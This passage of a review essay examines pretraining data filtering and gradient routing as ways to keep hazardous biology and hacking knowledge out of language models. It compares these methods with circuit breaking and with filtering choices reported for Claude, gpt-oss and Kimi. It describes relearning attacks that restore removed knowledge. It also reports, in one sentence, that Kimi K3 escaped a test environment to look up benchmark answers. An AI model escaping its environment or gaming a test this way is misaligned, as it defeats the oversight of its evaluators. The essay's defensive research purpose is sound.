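| List and classifier | List | 25.2 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

On the fill-in questions, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, all four filtered models scored within two points of chance, but the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above it. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored 9 to 12 points above chance, even without the most guessable questions. Some knowledge may have survived, or the remaining questions may still contain cues. With roughly a thousand questions in each test, random variation can move a score by two or three points, so these results don't show which of the four filters removes the most knowledge.

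Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing the exam-style text that teaches a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. To check, the team applied the term list to about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, then continued training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on them. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

On the original biology test, with no questions dropped, the strong filter reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 39.9%. That is a 46% reduction in accuracy above chance, compared with 33% for Chen and colleagues, who used the same measure. Some of the loss was unexpectedly on the 405 questions that other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, where accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.1%. Choosing the right option on those questions apparently takes some knowledge of biology as well as the ability to recognize patterns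 in how test writers word the answers.

Filtering seems to do little harm to the model's other abilities, with MMLU falling by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also jumped by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice training, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of filtering. To measure the effect on neighbouring knowledge, the team tracked school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, because those questions overlap too much with WMDP. It therefore remains unclear how much filtering would affect a virology student, and virology is where RMU did most of its damage.

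### How often the filter was wrong

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites *Deep Ignorance* as an example of how imprecise easily obtained labels can be, and attributes 44% precision at 98% recall to the *Deep Ignorance* classifier. O'Brien and colleagues report those figures for the term list, which is applied before the classifier.

Neither figure measures the list's performance on the web. Precision was 58% when the team first tested the list on WMDP papers, rewrites and other texts. It fell to 44% when they added web documents that Llama had labelled, but those documents all came from pages that the list had already flagged, so every harmless one counted as a false alarm. Recall is biased upward, because the list could not miss any of the added web documents, and the other target documents were papers from the corpus that had supplied the terms, or rewrites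 of such papers.

Llama's labels allow a better estimate of precision. Llama assigned about 8,500 of roughly 74,900 flagged web documents to the target, or 11%. If that share holds for the whole corpus, about 4 million of the 35 million documents that the list removed from pretraining belonged to the target. Llama's instructions favoured a positive answer, so the true share may be lower.

Nobody labelled the web documents that the list let through, so recall on the web can't be estimated in a comparable way. Even a recall of 98% would have left about 80,000 target documents in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the drop in WMDP scores that recall was high enough. The drop is reasonable evidence about documents that teach what WMDP tests, but weak evidence about anything else. Shilov and colleagues worry that leftover documents will matter more over time, since larger models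 learn more from each example.

Some errors also got past the second stage. The classifier confirmed the removal of an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short and a news report on oil prices. Most of the removed pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, look harmless too. Llama was told to lean towards a positive label only for technical text about COVID, but the classifier may have learned to flag almost any discussion of the pandemic, and the very low threshold would have made this worse. A reader of the written description would not have made that mistake, and the experts' papers give no reason to remove such documents either.

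The team released a model trained on data from the two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, close to the share expected from Llama's labels. They left this model out of their comparison of filters, although including it would have shown how much of the effect remains when the boundary is narrower.

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much harmless text hurt the model so little, and concluded that filtering too little is the more common problem. Their results support this for general ability. A broad filter may also catch text that a precise one would miss, from hazardous branches of biology that share vocabulary with the listed papers. But the strong filter's extra removals in the final phase made no clear difference to WMDP scores, and no other test in the study could have detected a benefit.

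### Relearning, and the comparison with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied to models after training. Like Representation Rerouting, which Zhu and colleagues tested with their textbooks, circuit breaking pushes the model's activations on forget texts away from the original ones. A second version also disturbs the activations during training to draw out hidden knowledge, and trains against whatever appears.

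Before any relearning, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on fill-in questions. But after a small amount of training on the WMDP forget papers, the circuit-broken model was back at the level of the unfiltered one. It also lost its protection when the team trained it on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a well-meaning user might remove the protection by accident. The filtered models' scores did not change after training on the Wikipedia text, as one would expect if the models had never learned the knowledge.

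The filtered models' scores rose when they trained on the forget papers. O'Brien and colleagues call a model resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model afterwards. By that standard, the filtered models stayed resistant for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken models did. That is still a small amount, less than 0.06% of their earlier training. The rising scores don't support a claim as strong as Casper's, in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts."

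Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such a run would cost less than $100 in computing. They treat the run as enough to reverse the filter, although the filtered models had not fully caught up by its end. O'Brien and colleagues answer that computing was never the main obstacle, because someone would need a good collection of texts, which is expensive to assemble if WMDP is any guide. They concede that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a collection relates to how well it works.

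Filtering also no longer has the best reported resistance to relearning. *DETER* reports that, in tests on medicine, training a model to suppress the target knowledge throughout pretraining slows relearning substantially more than filtering does, with little change in performance on general text.

### What a filter cannot reach

To test how well filtered models use knowledge supplied in a prompt, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from abstracts in the forget corpus, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking defended better against this because it disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the text comes from, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the widest range of tests. None of the models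 withstood relearning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues originally played down this weakness, on the grounds that a person who can search for the information hardly needs the model. O'Brien has since changed his mind, and wrote in autumn 2026 that he worries the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He points out that he already knows how to program and still gets an enormous amount of help from AI systems. The same property can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

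The team also tried replacing true knowledge with false information. Claude rewrote the forget papers twice, once with errors that a layperson would not notice and once with obvious nonsense about cell biology. Mixing these documents into the final training phase did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and scores on the hazardous questions often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewrites made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit cues in the answers. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the false claims did not form a consistent account that a model could learn as true.

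Some targets may not suit filtering at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to sway with examples in the prompt. They suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas a general willingness to comply doesn't depend on particular facts. The breadth of the filter may also matter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge from the studies so far that filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains gives more durable protection than filtering out niche topics. If they are right, a narrow specification may fail even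 when the filter implements it perfectly, perhaps because the model can work out the missing knowledge from related material.

### One corpus behind the filter and the tests

The filter's terms, most of the classifier's target examples, the relearning texts and the test questions all come from WMDP. WMDP's makers did not publish which paper each question came from, so O'Brien and colleagues could not simply leave out the sources of some questions and test whether the filter still removed the answers.

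This shared origin makes the removal test easier to pass, as it did for unlearning, but it makes the relearning test harder to pass. The forget papers are close to ideal study material for the test questions, and someone relearning from other texts would probably make slower progress. The resistance result is therefore more convincing than the removal result. Later work with the released models still draws its training papers and test questions from the same source. *Bergson*, a library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training text, was demonstrated on the strongly filtered model, again with WMDP papers for training and WMDP questions for testing.

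The filter reaches documents that no expert listed, since a few thousand terms from 15,231 papers removed tens of millions of web pages. It may also reach unlisted subjects if they share enough vocabulary with the listed ones, but the study did not test this. O'Brien and colleagues say that a real deployment would need a careful boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content, and that they used the existing benchmark as their target instead of drawing one.

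### A target with ready-made labels

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where no classifier is needed to decide what to remove. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, and public databases already record which organism or virus a protein comes from. The researchers could therefore define the target as a category, viral proteins, and vary its breadth. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and narrower ones removed only the proteins of certain groups of viruses. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the filtered data.

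Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size, mainly because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger. Using database labels avoided the errors of a term list and a learned classifier, but anyone who had the removed proteins could still restore the lost performance through further training, which cost about $80 for the largest model.

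## Filters in released models: Claude, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models for research, and even their unfiltered model knew little of the target subject. The choice between a narrow target and a broad one matters more for companies whose models people use every day. A capable model may work around the small gap left by a narrow target, but a broad target removes knowledge that scientists and programmers use. Three developers have published some of their experience, though only one has compared a model it released with a version trained without the filtering.

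### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filtering

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering's main advantage is that nobody can trick a model into revealing what it never learned, or get that knowledge by stealing its weights.

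But when Anthropic removed only text directly about these weapons, Wei wrote, the models' abilities in the two fields changed relatively little. Broader filters had mixed results. He thought more research could have improved these filters, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. He was not sure the reduction in risk would justify that. He also expected filtering to lose value as models increasingly use tools to do their own research. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations and are easier to update when a new threat appears.

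Wei gave no figures, and "relatively little" could describe even the result that Chen and colleagues published, a cut of one third, or 2.9 percentage points, in accuracy above chance. Wei may have had that experiment or later ones in mind. He thought filtering might still suit research papers on controlling AI systems, or other areas where the knowledge has few beneficial uses.

His account describes experiments and does not establish that any released Claude model had a weapons filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "deduplication and classification" among the methods for cleaning training data but names no subject that the company removed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training data in almost the same way. The protections Anthropic lists against chemical and biological misuse are classifiers, controls on who can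 get exemptions from them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to new attacks and security against theft of the weights. Filtering is not on that list, which fits Wei's account.

Anthropic's tests for biological risk also make filtering look weaker than WMDP does. In 2025, Anthropic mainly studied whether a model could help people through long, multi-step tasks, and it gave models search and research tools when testing their knowledge. A filter could greatly lower a closed-book score but barely change results on tests like these. In some computational biology tasks, Anthropic found that models could score very highly by searching the literature or recalling published work, without doing the reasoning the tasks were meant to measure.

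### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but thought people needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, and how the loss of dangerous ability compared with the loss of neighbouring knowledge. He also asked whether the tests were textbook-style questions or practical tasks for agents, and whether the company had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

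He also asked what had replaced the removed text. His own team had replaced it with additional general biology text, which he said prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The replacement documents that Chen and colleagues used did not necessarily restore the biology. If Anthropic's broader filters also lacked replacement biology text, they may have looked more harmful to that knowledge than they needed to be.

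O'Brien also thinks a company doesn't have to choose one boundary for everybody. It could train a model on filtered data for more than 99% of its users, then continue training a copy on the removed documents and offer that copy to registered biologists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because offering versions with and without advanced virology would mean training two separate models, at a prohibitive cost. The objection is weaker against O'Brien's plan, in which both versions share the expensive first stage. The second stage might still be long, since his team's filtered models had not fully caught up after 300 million tokens of relearning. Slow relearning hinders attackers, but under this plan it would also add to the developer's training costs.

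Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them, a problem that neither arrangement would solve.

O'Brien's argument is stronger for open-weight models. A company that runs Claude on its own computers can put classifiers around it, which the company considers a better defence than filtering. Classifiers and refusals don't last once people can download a model, so a developer who releases its weights and rejects filtering has little else to rely on. Wei's point about search tools still applies, because people can connect a downloaded model to the internet, and O'Brien later treated this weakness as more important.

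Wei's reasons imply that, to change his mind, a filter would have to make a capable model much less helpful with weapons, even when the model can search, while leaving it useful to life scientists. He did not name such a result himself. O'Brien asked for a published comparison of filtered and unfiltered models that describes the filter and measures both kinds of knowledge. He also wanted to see how the effect changes with model size. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research hoped to study this but lacked the computing power. Such a comparison could satisfy O'Brien but not Wei if it tested the models without search tools.

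### What OpenAI's comparison measured

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. To remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, it reused the filters it had made for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also reduced several biology-related datasets to about half their size. It therefore reduced this broader category without trying to remove it entirely.

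Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case in which an implementation of filtering proved "ineffective". The finding comes from Wallace and colleagues, who compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology because OpenAI had not reduced its biology data in the same way. After training both models not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what either could do, they found that the two performed similarly on biology too.

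This result is evidence about the effect of halving the biology data. Wallace and colleagues say so in their chart caption, but in the main text they call it a finding about "pre-training filtering", and Casper and colleagues use even stronger wording. To measure the effect of the weapons filter, OpenAI would have needed a model trained without it, and Wallace and colleagues do not say that o4-mini was such a model. If both models had the filter, comparing them could not show its effect.

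Halving a collection is also a poor way to remove a fact. Suppose that a fact appears in ten documents and that each document has an even chance of staying in the training data. The probability that all ten disappear is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

The probability is one in four for a fact that appears in only two documents. Removing documents from a field at random therefore mostly risks losing its rarest facts, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

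Gpt-oss and o4-mini also differ in more than their biology data, unlike the matched pairs of models trained by Chen and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues. GPQA, one of the general tests used to match gpt-oss with o4-mini, includes biology questions, so two models with similar GPQA scores are already somewhat likely to perform similarly in biology.

The comparison suggests that a mild reduction across a whole field is not enough to weaken a capable model in that field. Wallace and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because further training on biology text may not quickly make gpt-oss more dangerous either. But the comparison doesn't test removing a whole field, which Casper and colleagues consider more durable than removing niche topics.

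Outsiders can rarely settle such questions from what companies publish. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents released with models often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing this took. A researcher whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about filtering at private AI companies said, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." A mistake in an open-weight model is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month.

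### Kimi K3.1 Pro without its hacking data

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want the model to extend what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot also had a version trained with that material included, and it ran both versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. This comparison is more direct than OpenAI's.

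| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. Much of this was reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for completing tasks) across hundreds of subject areas. The cuts presumably applied to this later stage, so K3.1 Pro would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks.

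The additional training raised the score by 57.2 points with the attack material and by 47.7 points without it:

$$\frac{81 - 33.3}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{47.7}{57.2} \approx 83\%$$

About five sixths of the improvement therefore remained after the cuts. Some of it probably came from general programming skill, since finding and exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as debugging. Some may have come from attack material that Moonshot's specification missed. The score doesn't show how much each contributed, which matters because a better filter could catch the missed material but couldn't remove the programming skill.

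The cuts look more effective when measured by failures, because they doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Score differences near the top of a test can understate differences in skill, because a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to score higher. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the cuts removed about 27% of the improvement instead of 17%. Harder tasks might have shown a larger effect.

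Moonshot's aim was also more modest than removing an ability. It was to keep K3.1 Pro from surpassing other developers' open models at hacking. The cuts achieved this on this test, where K3.1 Pro is behind DeepSeek's open model but would have been ahead without them. However, a model can meet this standard and still be very good at hacking, and the standard loosens whenever another developer releases a stronger open model.

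### How far general skill can fill the gap

Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity, and attributes its improvement there over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, to general improvement in the model. On many general tests, Opus 5 is comparable to Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and sometimes better, but it is substantially worse at exploiting software flaws. General skill seems to give a model some hacking ability without making it as good as the best models. The comparison is only suggestive, because omitting specialised training is different from removing a subject from the data, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

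Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness. NIST, the US standards agency, published results from tests by UK and US government institutes in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Refusals probably don't explain the gap, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. If he is right, K3 may have learned little about attacks because Fable's safeguards blocked many of the relevant answers, acting as an unplanned filter. This explanation is conjecture and depends on Kratsios's allegation. Even if it is correct, such a gap may not last, since K3.1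 Pro, which was trained with attack material removed, went on to solve 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test.

Moonshot's test measures how well a model exploits flaws, while the network test requires it to link many steps, so neither score measures hacking ability as a whole. Removing examples of exploits might lower the first score and leave the second almost unchanged. Developers also have to keep models from looking up the answers, which is becoming harder. Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online.

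A score on attacks also doesn't show how much the cuts reduced harmless abilities. K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It is still strong at coding, but without a score for the uncut version, we can't tell whether it lost any of that ability. A coding test also doesn't measure how well the model can help people defend their systems. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, given how closely hacking is tied to defensive security.

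The argument for filtering whole fields is hardest to apply to hacking, because it would leave a model that knows little programming, and few of Moonshot's customers would want one. A developer could still sell a model that knows little virology, although it would be less useful for science.

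## Incomplete labels during pretraining: token filtering and gradient masking

Even when developers have drawn the boundary between hazardous and harmless content well, a filter that removes whole documents can discard the harmless parts of documents it flags and leave hazardous passages in those it doesn't, so the model still learns from them. Token filtering is meant to reduce both errors by classifying each word separately. Gradient routing is designed for data with some labels missing, and is meant to steer what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text into a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Researchers have tested both methods mostly on harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, such as medicine, Spanish and general biology.

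### Filtering words instead of documents

A model can learn a subject from fragments. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned basic French from occasional short passages in otherwise English training documents. A document filter would have had to discard those English pages or let the French through.

Medical content is also spread widely. About 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages on which Rathi and Radford trained their models, contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and half of the tokens in those documents were not medical.

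Token filtering acts on the training loss. A model normally learns by raising the log-probability of each token $x_t$ given the text before it. Token filtering multiplies each token's term by a mask $m_t$, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With loss masking, the model is never trained to predict medical words. The words stay in the text as context for later words, so the model may still learn something about them. Removal, a stricter version, also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, which hides the word from the model but leaves gaps in otherwise useful sentences.

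### Labels from descriptions of a model's features

Labelled words are harder to find or generate than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford got theirs using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They used a public one with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, such as "references to health and medical information", and Claude Sonnet 4 judged each description against the written definition of medicine. After the researchers dropped the descriptions that matched their features poorly, 600 medical features remained.

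A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough because general health features also respond to biochemistry. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

The written definition therefore had to be applied to 16,000 short descriptions instead of millions of documents. Its coverage depends on which features the autoencoder has. If the autoencoder had no feature for some branch of medicine, the labels would cover that branch only where more general features responded to it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that autoencoders for small models may not have varied enough features in harder domains.

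Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens, half of them medical. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computer security. It was built on a 224-million-parameter model trained for the purpose and reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents. A similar classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a bigger general-purpose model, reached 0.812.

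### Seven thousand against thirty

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To compare filters, they asked how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one does:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used by the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with token removal was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. For the same loss in medical performance, token filtering consistently reduced biology performance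 less than document filtering did.

The gap between 7,000 and 30 probably exaggerates the practical difference. The slowdown is based on loss, which token filtering directly changes, and Rathi and Radford call loss a somewhat "privileged" measure for this reason. They also used the feature-based labels to clean the medical test text, so a branch of medicine that the features missed could be absent from the test too. The two kinds of filter were much closer on multiple-choice exams. Both brought the 1.8-billion-parameter model to around chance on two sets of medical questions, although the token-filtered models scored lower on one of those sets and on the medical parts of MMLU.

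The models differed more clearly when they wrote free-form answers. The token-filtered models answered far fewer common health questions correctly than the document-filtered one. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with removal said that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of everyday requests. One might expect removal to make this training harder, because a model that knows no medicine could be bad at recognising medical questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered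 model generalized worst, refusing everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation is that the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. If they are right, the model would tend to refuse the kind of material the filter removed, and would be less likely to refuse medical material the filter missed. In a test on small models, token filtering also made it harder for the models to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach such a model to refuse one and discuss the other.

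### How much do bad labels matter?

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford made it worse on purpose by flipping some of its decisions at random. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ and they flip a share $r$ of its decisions, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.89$ and $r = 0.05$, the error rate rises from 11% to about 15%. Similarly small increases made filtering significantly less effective, and this decline levelled off only once the labels were poor.

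A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by flagging more text. A very aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew. They also lowered performance across all subjects, so the developer needs more computing and data to make up for the poor classifier.

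A classifier can also become more accurate than the weaker one that labelled its training data. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and trained 224-million-parameter classifiers on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying documents. The paper does not explain the difference. The amount of training data may be part of the reason, since the same collection supplied millions of labelled tokens but only 128,000 labelled documents. Token classifiers also did nearly as well when their training labels covered whole sentences or documents, so a developer who can't get word-level labels loses little accuracy.

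These results are encouraging for noisy labels but less informative about missing ones. Random label flips affect every branch of medicine equally, and the weak classifiers were trained on samples from the full range of labelled text. If an expert forgot a whole subtopic, a stronger classifier could correct the labels only if the subtopic was similar enough to the rest of medicine.

Such an omission would also be hard to repair partway through training. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, filtering was about ten times less effective than when they started at the beginning.

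Even perfect labels for medical knowledge would miss text that makes a model better at medicine without mentioning medicine. Rathi and Radford think their results show that, at the model sizes they tested, detecting knowledge is still a good substitute for detecting which text improves the skill. They suggest that future filters could select text by its measured influence on a skill, so nobody would have to describe what that text looks like.

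### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps the target text in the training data and controls which parameters that text can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), and Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves a small part of every layer for the target before training starts, then treats each text according to its label.

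| Label | Reserved part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Learns | Works as usual but does not change |
| None | Learns | Learns |
| Confidently harmless | Switched off | Learns |

The texts confidently labeled harmless train the rest of the network to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero, which should delete the target knowledge and leave other knowledge intact.

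Filtering would be simpler if the labels were complete, so the case for gradient routing depends on what happens to target texts that nobody labelled. These texts can change the whole network, but Cloud and colleagues propose that the effect of these texts mostly ends up in the reserved part anyway, which they call absorption. Labelled texts create useful features in the reserved part, and these features then help to predict related unlabelled texts. Because the predictions are already good, the rest of the network has little left to learn from those texts.

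The last step is plausible because training raises the score of the correct next word by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose an unlabelled Spanish story continues with "perro". A model without Spanish might give the word a probability of 0.01, so $1 - p$ is 0.99. If the reserved part has learned Spanish from labelled stories and raises the probability to 0.9, $1 - p$ falls to 0.1, and the rest of the network changes much less.

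Cloud and colleagues found signs of this effect with very narrow labels. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations. After training, the words most aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, which they had not routed. A developer who wanted to remove only California would therefore have lost some other states too.

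They also routed 20 common words related to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. At first, deleting the reserved part harmed the model's performance on general text more than on the papers in the WMDP biology forget corpus. The researchers then repaired the model with a little general training and retrained it on two of the papers. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before deletion on the WMDP papers and 0.03 higher on general text, or about 20% and 3% higher in perplexity. The increase on the WMDP papers barely changed when the 20 words were left out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. However, papers on almost every branch of virology use words this common, so the list did not leave out a subtopic the way an expert might.

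### Spanish with missing labels

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by training a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the target. They mixed a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled texts. With document filtering, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories, meaning the model was learning the language. With SGTM, the loss fell much more slowly and stayed higher than with filtering at every error rate above zero.

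They measured how much got through as leakage. When 20% of the Spanish stories were undiscovered, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text went undetected. Leakage was higher in smaller models and fell steadily as they grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

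The protection makes the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish undiscovered, the SGTM model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. Shilov and colleagues also varied false alarms and misses together, and found that filtering matched SGTM at removing Spanish only when no Spanish was missed.

Shilov and colleagues then looked for absorption inside the network. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than in the others, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they measured a model whose Spanish training text had all been labelled. The results show where new Spanish text would push a well-separated network, but not how the separation forms when labels are missing. The other parameters also received updates of similar size from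 Spanish and English, which they say gradient size alone can't explain.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested missing labels on more realistic subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for every restricted subject. They trained models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half of the training data had labels, the model without the relevant modules did as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary one after 85%. GRAM clearly worked better, but a model 60% of the way through training has still learned a good deal, some of it presumably general language that no method would remove. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage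 to absorption, but list confirming this directly as an open question.

### Biology in Wikipedia

To test realistic labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They gave each article one label from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles labelled as medicine or chemistry can contain plenty of biology, so the labelling errors are systematic, unlike the random ones in the Spanish test. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

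The table expresses each loss as a percentage reduction in compute. A figure of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less compute than it actually used.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, leaving the equivalent of training with 1% of the original compute, compared with 5% for the weak filter. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but much less than the weak one. On other subjects, its loss was equivalent to about 6% of the compute according to the main text, or 5% according to the detailed analysis. The filters improved on these subjects because they replaced the removed articles with more text about them. A second experiment targeting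 military articles showed a similar pattern.

Shilov and colleagues also retrained the models on an equal mix of biology and other articles, and counted the biology tokens each needed to match a model from which biology had never been removed. RMU needed 13 million, the weak filter 85 million, and SGTM and the strict filter 92 million each. The 92 million tokens amount to about two thirds of the biology text in the whole training set, so relearning was close to teaching the subject again. But SGTM needed only 8% more tokens than the weak filter, and part of that gap may exist because the SGTM model was slightly weaker at general knowledge. When the researchers compared it with weakly filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, it took about the same number of retraining steps to relearn biology. The SGTM model also recovered biology faster at first, which suggests that some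 of the knowledge was only shallowly removed.

The same topic classifier produced the training labels and selected the biology test articles. The experiment therefore shows that SGTM removes what the classifier classifies as biology better than a filter using the same labels does. It does not separately measure how well SGTM removes the biology that the labels missed in medical articles.

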